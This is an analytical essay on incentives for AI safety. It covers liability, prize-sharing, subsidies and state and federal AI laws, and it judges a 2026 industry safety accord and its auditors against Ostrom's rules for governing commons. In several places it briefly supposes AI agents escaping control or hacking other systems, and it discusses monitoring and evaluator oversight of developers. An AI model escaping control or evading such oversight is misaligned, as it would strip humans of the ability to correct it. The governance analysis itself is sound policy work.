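Liability gives a developer a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the damages it avoids. A safe harbour removes that reason once the developer meets a set standard, but it gives the developer certainty about what to do. Amodei opposes using AI regulation as a safe harbour. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he wants companies to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every AI law. Amodei and Mowshowitz also think liability alone isn't enough. Some Democrats want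 to strengthen liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

### How much liability would stop a race

In Tan's model, the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to race. Liability can discourage racing because only the leader pays it. If a leader whose system turns out to be misaligned must pay K, the racing threshold becomes

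V = [I + (1 − π)K] / [(1 − 2S)π].

In the earlier example, the investment I was 8, the chance of alignment π was 80%, and each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Deployment was worthwhile for the two players combined only if the system's value V exceeded 60. If the follower gets no share of that value, players race when V exceeds 10 without liability, 35 with a liability K of 100, and 60 with a K of 200. The liability has to be twice one player's loss because it must account for both players' losses.

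Tan accepts that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, though even a smaller sum would raise the threshold. Tan recommends liability mainly for disasters that society would survive. Because nobody could collect after an extinction, Tan wants developers to hand over the money before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate.

The formula doesn't quite fit that plan, since under it the leader pays only if the system is misaligned. If the leader forfeited the money for any uncertified deployment, a penalty of 40 would deter it as much as one of 200, because the loss would be certain instead of 20% likely. The certificate would then have to be hard to get, since a developer that had one could deploy without risking the money.

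### Sharing the prize

Tan's other remedy is to raise S, the follower's share of the value. With the same numbers, a share of about 42% raises the racing threshold to 60 without any liability. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the share has to be 49%. At 50%, leading has no advantage.

The two remedies can substitute for each other:

| Follower's share | Liability needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 200 |
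| 10% | 152 |
| 30% | 56 |
| 42% | 0 |

Tan suggests sharing the prize through a windfall clause, a binding promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. The effect depends on who receives the money. If the leader gave half the prize to the public instead of to its rival, the racing threshold would rise only from 10 to 20. To raise it to 60, the leader would have to give the public about 83% of the prize.

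A promise to share the prize would also be hard to enforce, because a state that came to dominate its rivals could ignore it. Prize-sharing looks more practical among companies in one country, where the government could collect the money as a tax and would still be strong enough to enforce payment.

### When cheaper computing power backfires

Governments can give developers cheap computing power in the hope that they will use some of it for safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their computing power between safety and performance. Better performance makes a developer more likely to win the race but can also make its system harder to keep safe.

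Three numbers determine the result. α is how quickly safety improves with more computing power, β is the same for performance, and θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes disaster less likely only if

θ < α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the critical value of θ is 1. A developer with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster doubles its computing power and divides it between safety and performance as before. That chance rises to about 83% if θ is 0.5, but falls to about 77% if θ is 1.5.

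A discount for only one developer can also backfire. If safety gets harder as performance rises, a modest discount can intensify the race and make disaster more likely. A very large discount can make disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. That result assumes a fixed prize, which gives the leader no reason to keep improving performance once it is far ahead. A real company would probably keep improving, because a better model brings in more customers.

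Subsidising the most cautious developer doesn't always help. Jensen and colleagues find that it is the better choice if only the winner can cause a disaster and that developer is much more worried than its rivals about the difficulty of safety. If it is only slightly more worried, the subsidy can make things worse, because its rivals cut corners to keep up. These results come from computer calculations for many combinations of assumptions, so there may be exceptions.

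The subsidies in the model are for computing power of any kind, and developers decide how to use it, so the subsidies are not selective incentives for safety. Jensen and colleagues do not study discounts conditional on a developer committing to a certain level of safety, which they leave for later work.

### Rewards or penalties

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, compare the two in a race where developers copy whichever strategy pays best. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one, but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its own gains. When the prize for winning is large, there are three cases:

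- If p is above 1 − 1/(3s), safe development spreads without help.
- If p is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), developers would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe development spreads.
- If p is below 1 − 1/s, developers as a group do better by taking the risk.

For unsafe developers that work 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are about 33% and 78%.

Incentives are needed only in the middle case, where slowing down unsafe developers usually works at least as well as speeding up safe ones. Rewards do better only if they slow the giver considerably but speed up the recipient by much more. When the risk is low, however, effective penalties, unlike rewards, discourage fast development that would have been worthwhile. Han and colleagues therefore favour penalties when the risk is known to be high and rewards when the level of risk is unknown.

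The second half of that advice is less convincing for catastrophic risk, because the model assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster could also kill bystanders, risk-taking would benefit society in far fewer cases, and discouraging it by mistake would do less harm.

In the model, developers reward and penalize each other, which slows down those who do it. A safe developer that rewards others always does worse than one that doesn't, so developers free-ride on the rewards too. A government can avoid this by taxing everyone to fund the rewards.

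### How a weak rule can lower safety

Incentives can also fail because they target the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a market in which a developer builds a general-purpose model, then a specialist company adapts it and can make it safer. In this market, customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

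In a simple version, each company gets half the revenue, and its costs rise with the square of the improvement it makes. Without regulation, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.40, below its current 0.50. The developer can now do nothing for safety, knowing that the specialist will have to reach 0.40 anyway. The specialist does the minimum, and safety falls to 0.40. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, while one below 0.375 has no effect and one slightly above 0.50 raises it.

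Rules for both companies work better. If the developer has to reach 0.50 and the specialist 1.00, safety doubles and both companies earn about a third more than without regulation. An informal promise wouldn't achieve this, because the specialist would gain by doing less once the developer had done its part.

Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule for the specialist backfires whenever safety is the only quality that matters, costs rise in this way and both companies share the revenue. The model leaves out harm to people who aren't customers, but it still gives governments a reason to be wary of regulating only the hospitals, banks and other businesses that use AI.

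### What the laws reward

Frontier AI laws in California and New York avoid that mistake because they cover the developers of the models, but they offer fairly weak incentives.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Fines of this size would do little to deter a company that could save $30 billion by skipping a safety measure.

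SB 53 can penalise a developer for breaking its own published promises, which gives developers a reason to promise less. The law helps mainly by making safety efforts more visible, so that customers, investors and other regulators can respond to them.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to rewarding contributors. Signing is voluntary, but developers must comply with the underlying AI Act either way. A company that follows the code can prove compliance more easily, and the European Commission can take the company's commitments into account when setting fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide sales. Most leading Western developers signed in 2025, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

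*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals before Congress, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| Law or bill | Main duty or power | Incentive for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework | Avoid fines of up to $1 million |
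| RAISE Act | Publish a framework and report incidents | Avoid fines of up to $3 million |
| EU code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks | Simpler compliance and possibly lower fines |
| FRONTIER Act | Undergo evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Avoid a government block |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Permission to sell |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Admit government evaluators and accept liability for a model's unintended actions | Avoid damages and a government block |

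The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, gave larger developers more duties, including independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three.

The MONITOR Act probably offers the strongest incentive, because a developer couldn't earn anything from a new model until the model was approved. Unlike liability, a licence takes effect before a catastrophe. But a licence for release doesn't restrain a company that uses a dangerous model only for its own research. The SAFE AI draft could go further by letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months.

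Developers also try to influence the incentives they face. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop dangerous releases. About six weeks later, Amodei publicly proposed stricter rules that, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, would let government or licensed testers block a frontier model's internal training as well as its release.

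### A legal speed limit

Under Amodei's proposal, developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The wait is meant to keep AI from speeding up its own development too quickly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that outside evaluators found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

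A legally required wait removes much of the disadvantage of slowing down, because a developer's domestic rivals have to wait too. In the two-developer game, racing gains a developer 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival races. Any fine above 2 therefore makes holding back the better choice, whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half the violations, the fine has to exceed 4. Such a fine works even in the last round of the game, when developers can no longer punish each other. But if breaking the rule could bring a permanent lead, the fine would have to be much larger.

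Anthropic's own 14-day wait doesn't apply to safety and security work. If the law had the same exemption, developers could use their newest model for safety work while they waited, without taking much away from their other research. But they would also have a reason to describe capability research as safety work. The outside evaluators Amodei wants, modelled on bank supervisors, would make this mislabelling harder to hide. The evaluators would also have to decide what counts as "significantly more capable", since a developer might split one large improvement into several small ones.

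Another weakness of a fixed wait as an incentive is that a careful developer waits just as long as a careless one. Amodei's separate proposal to block more capable models unless their safety has improved to match is better in this respect, because a developer could move ahead sooner by making its model safer.

### When only one state offers incentives

States can also free-ride on each other's incentives. Suppose actors 1 and 2 are in one country and the other three are abroad. A government that counts only its own actors' combined stake of 80 will choose a subsidy of 37.5%, which raises total effort to 80 units. Its taxpayers pay 30, and the other countries benefit without paying. Another unit would be worth only 0.25 to the actors abroad, so their governments have no reason to add one.

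A penalty in only one country puts that country's developers at a disadvantage. In the two-developer game, if one developer faces a fine above 2 and the other faces none, the first holds back and gets 0 while its rival races and gets 5. Jensen and colleagues note that governments may therefore regulate too little to help their own developers compete.

Rules that apply to sales are harder to escape by relocating. A developer has to follow the EU's rules for any model it sells there, wherever the developer is based. California's law similarly affects companies that serve customers across the United States, so other states can leave regulation to California.

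Congress has considered stopping California from doing that work. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft from June, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. A national minimum would limit free-riding among states without preventing willing states from doing more.

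A government can't use access to customers to enforce a limit on internal research in the same way, because a foreign developer could break the limit without selling anything in that country. Amodei therefore combines the speed limit with tighter controls on exports to China. According to Parekh, Amodei says the American lead is rarely above 6 to 12 months. If the limit slowed American developers by more than that lead, the most capable models would be foreign, and American inspectors would have no access to them.

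## Self-regulation judged by Ostrom's rules for shared resources

While Congress debates such laws, the American government has asked the leading developers to regulate themselves. Some groups can do this. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water. These are common-pool resources, meaning that it is hard to keep anyone out, as with a public good, but whatever one user takes is lost to the rest.

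In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that users would ruin a shared resource unless they divided it into private property or a government controlled it. Ostrom described communities that relied on neither and kept their resource productive for centuries, as well as others that failed.

In 1517 the Swiss village of Törbel ruled that no citizen could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The official who fined violators kept half the money. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, drew lots each September for a list of fishing spots, and each boat then moved to the next spot each day. Anyone who fished in the wrong place would meet the fisher whose turn it was, so nobody had to pay for patrols.

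Pumping from the groundwater basins around Los Angeles was closer to a race, because each town and water company had a reason to pump before its neighbours emptied the basin. In the West Basin, the falling water table let in seawater. Users there agreed in the 1950s to cut back, but only once the holders of 80% of the water rights had signed, so no one risked cutting back almost alone. A pending lawsuit put pressure on those who refused. None of the AI companies' 2026 offers to slow down had a trigger as definite as the 80% threshold.

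Ostrom drew eight design principles from the institutions that lasted:

| Principle | Example from Ostrom's cases |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Outsiders who bought land in Törbel got no right to the pasture |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Törbel tied the number of cows to each family's winter feed |
| Participation in rule-making by most of those affected | Irrigators in Valencia elect the officials who run their canals |
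| Monitoring by users, or by people accountable to them | Japanese villages sent detectives to patrol their forests |
| Graduated sanctions | Minor offenders in those villages paid in cash or sake, while the worst risked banishment |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Valencia's water court meets every Thursday outside the cathedral |
| Government recognition of the right to organise | Canadian officials ignored a Nova Scotia harbour's own fishing rules, which left them fragile |
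| Nested layers, for larger systems | Nine Philippine irrigation associations formed a federation |

In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues compared Ostrom's principles with 91 later studies and found them well supported, though mostly for fairly small groups managing natural resources.

### Who pays for enforcement

Somebody has to watch for violations of the rules and punish them. Monitoring and punishment are themselves public goods, because everyone benefits when others comply, including those who did nothing to enforce the rules. This is the second-order free-rider problem.

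Suppose exposing a violator costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of five developers. The group would gain 20, but no developer will spend 10 to get 4. If the violator must pay a fine of 14 and whoever caught it keeps half, the enforcer gets 7 plus the original 4, which is more than the 10 it spent. Törbel's rule worked this way, while Alanya's rotation solved the problem by making enforcement take very little effort.

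Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested enforcement in the laboratory in 1992. Participants were willing to pay to fine one another, but when they could not talk, the fees and fines offset the gains. Groups that talked once and chose their own system of fines earned about 90% of the maximum, after subtracting fees and fines.

In the repeated game between two developers, each punished the other by racing. Developers need no extra incentive to punish this way, because racing is profitable once a rival has started, but it makes everybody less safe. Milder punishments, such as publishing evidence against a rival, disadvantage the punisher but help the whole group. AI companies also have commercial reasons to stay quiet about each other. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, and Google both invests in Anthropic and competes with it.

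### The companies' promises and the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members develop common testing methods, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum does not inspect or fine its members.

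Each company also has its own rules. In a safety framework, a developer names the capabilities it would consider dangerous, promises to test for them, and says what safeguards it will add if a model has them. Anthropic published the first in 2023. At a summit in Seoul the next year, 16 companies promised to publish one. By 2025, 12 companies had done so, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

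On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI (part of his company SpaceX), and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company should have:

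1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that problems get fixed.

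The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord allows for these measures to become law eventually, but for now they are all voluntary. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the accord names no auditors, and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) finds no stated consequences for a company that ignores the accord.

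Deutscher (2026) writes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that signing required little change, since the companies already had several of these practices. Deutscher adds that existing controls do not always work, and gives the Hugging Face breach as an example.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

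| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline, and they may start work a month before the company settles the standards they are supposed to check.

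### Boundaries, fit and participation

Unlike Törbel, which could keep newcomers off its pasture, AI companies can't stop anyone else from training a model. Four of the six developers that had reached GPT-5's level by May 2026 signed the accord, but Moonshot and Alibaba did not. Microsoft and Amazon also didn't sign, though they belong to the Forum. These gaps matter more for preventing misuse than for keeping control of the strongest systems.

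The safety frameworks do better on fit, because they require stronger safeguards as a model becomes more dangerous. The accord gives a chipmaker and four or five model developers the same page of general duties, and lets each write its own minimum standards. That flexibility is useful when the technology changes every few months, but it also lets a company choose standards that suit its launch schedule.

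Participation seems strong if the companies count as the community. They know their models better than any official does and helped shape the rules, which should make them more willing to comply. But Ostrom's villagers lost their own pasture if they set the grazing limit too high, whereas most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm have no part in the accord. Smaller developers, who are already unhappy about the government's unpublished rules, have no part in it either.

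### Who watches the companies

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. An auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient, and a company can look for a lenient auditor. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careless auditors will undercut careful ones unless the audit market has rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. The problem is real, although both commentaries come from firms that sell audits and could gain from stricter standards.

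An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that the way auditors are paid can matter a lot. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

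The six companies could copy this without a new law by paying into a common fund that assigns the auditors. The fund would also ease the second-order problem, since no company would have to decide separately whether a thorough audit was worth the money. A company that disliked the results might still leave the fund, unless membership was valuable or the government made it compulsory.

The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would see more than an ordinary auditor does. They would report incidents and examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. He gives METR as an example of a suitable organisation. Such monitoring could detect a broken promise before a release, when there is still time to act on it.

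Karpf doubts that it would work without government enforcement. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because they are legally required to and can be punished if they refuse. Karpf also notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators paid a fifth of that would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were watching, and evaluators paid as much as its staff would probably depend on the industry's investors for their salaries. Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

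Karpf also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, which partly answers the complaint, but it still needs their permission to see the models. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's arrangement will create meaningful oversight. Legal powers don't guarantee effective oversight either. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had been too slow to force changes at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023.

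An evaluator that a company can dismiss is still better than none if the dismissal is public, because other developers and customers would at least see that something had gone wrong. That requires a contract that lets the evaluator publish its findings without the company's approval.

### What happened to earlier promises

Voluntary commitments have a mixed record. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight promises they had made to the Biden White House in 2023. The average was 53%, and OpenAI came first with 83%. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues could judge only what the companies had disclosed, so some may have had better security than they described, but rivals get little reassurance from promises that outsiders can't check.

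The frameworks have sometimes changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies still released their products.

Companies have been worse at keeping more expensive promises. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence. The following year, Fortune reported that the team doing this research had never received that computing power, and OpenAI dissolved the team. xAI missed its own deadline for a finished safety framework by about three months.

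Companies can also avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge not to train more dangerous models until adequate safeguards were ready, partly because its competitors had not made the same commitment. The villagers Ostrom studied changed their rules as a group, and a family could not raise its own grazing quota. The companies' decisions were understandable given their fear of being the only ones to hold back, but they mean that the least careful developer can influence everyone else's rules.

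### Penalties and disputes

Graduated sanctions work partly because a small first penalty reminds people that somebody is watching, without driving them out of the group. The accord has no penalties. A company that breaks it could lose recruits or customers, and California can fine a large developer for violating its own published framework. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI also faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach. Those pressures come from outside the accord, and a lawsuit usually begins only after the damage has happened.

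Two older industries show that penalties can make self-regulation more effective. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a code called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members, and they blamed the lack of explicit sanctions. American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The institute inspects every plant and shares its ratings with the industry's chief executives, and a poor rating can raise insurance costs. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees judged the institute largely successful and partly credited the federal regulator that backed it.

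So far the accord is closer to Responsible Care than to the nuclear model. The companies could move towards the nuclear model by letting inspectors compare them with one another and by showing every board the ratings.

The companies would also need a way to settle disputes, which might be over whether an agent's escape was an accident or negligence, or whether an evaluator had leaked a trade secret. Valencia's water court can hear a complaint and rule on it the same day, while a federal lawsuit can outlast several generations of AI models. The Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter in October according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), could take on this role. It has the standing to call the companies together, but political appointees may not be neutral toward a company that has quarrelled with the administration.

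### Recognition and nested layers

Of Ostrom's rules, the accord best meets the one on government recognition, which requires only that officials not undermine a group's right to make its own rules. The president went further by hosting the signing, but a presidential endorsement does not exempt companies from antitrust law. Subscribers had already sued four developers over the September declarations on pacing, which may make the companies cautious about discussing anything beyond technical standards.

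In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but accepts that it leaves other questions open. The state has given many successful industry bodies more than goodwill. American stockbrokers, for instance, answer to an industry regulator that the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would catch misuse of AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by businesses.

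The four layers of the accord are not nested in Ostrom's sense, because all of them are within one company or report to its board. A nested system would connect company rules to industry standards, national law and an international agreement, with each level handling what the one below can't. The upper levels are weak. The US and China have their incident hotline, but The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down wider cooperation that same week.

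Scott Shackelford and Rachel Dockery's *Governing AI* (2020) applies Ostrom's idea of polycentric governance to AI, with many overlapping bodies making rules and learning from each other instead of waiting for a single authority. Ostrom made the same case for climate change in 2009. The argument is stronger for climate than for some parts of AI safety, because any city that cuts its emissions helps a little, whereas securing model weights is closer to a weakest-link good, where everyone's protection depends on the least secure holder.

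Others reject relying on self-regulation for AI. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who were on OpenAI's board when it briefly dismissed Altman, wrote in 2024 that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, wants legal liability, regulation and a change in the incentives to race. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said of an earlier voluntary federal framework that the government also needs the power to block dangerous releases, according to CGTN (2026).

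Ostrom's examples show that users of a shared resource can often write and enforce good rules, but the Los Angeles groundwater pumpers did so with the backing of a court and data from the state. Her work therefore gives less support to self-regulation without government than it may seem to.

### How far the comparison holds

Safety from catastrophe differs from Törbel's pasture because one person's safety doesn't use up anyone else's. Törbel had to prevent overgrazing, whereas the problem in AI safety is partly that states and companies contribute too little. The industry's reputation may be the closest equivalent to a shared pasture. King, Lenox and Michael Barnett described in 2002 how one company's accident can damage public trust in all its competitors, which gives them a common interest in policing each other. That may help explain why rivals signed an accord two months after OpenAI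 disclosed the Hugging Face breach. But concern for reputation may give companies less reason to prevent near misses, since the public may never learn of them.

In 2003, Thomas Dietz, Ostrom and Paul Stern listed five conditions that make a commons easier to govern: users can monitor the resource easily, change is moderate, people meet often and know each other, outsiders are easy to exclude, and users support enforcement. The heads of the leading AI companies know each other, and many of their employees want enforceable limits. The other three conditions are largely missing. Training runs are easy to hide, new developers keep arriving, and the technology changes faster than almost anything Ostrom studied.

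Törbel's families also expected their grandchildren to use the same pasture, which gave them a reason to value a good reputation. A developer that expects the AI race to end within a few years has much less to gain from a good reputation.

The greatest difference is that villagers could learn from failure. If too many cows ate the grass one summer, the village could lower the quota the next. Some AI disasters could be irreversible. Suppose five developers each break a safety rule twice a year, and each violation has a 0.5% chance of causing such a disaster. The chance of at least one is then about 5% in one year and 39% over ten. A mild first penalty is reasonable for a late report or an incomplete test, since the company can correct it. A warning after the first offence may come too late if a company trains a model that could escape control, or releases the weights of one that could help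 make a pathogen, so somebody needs the power to stop the company beforehand.
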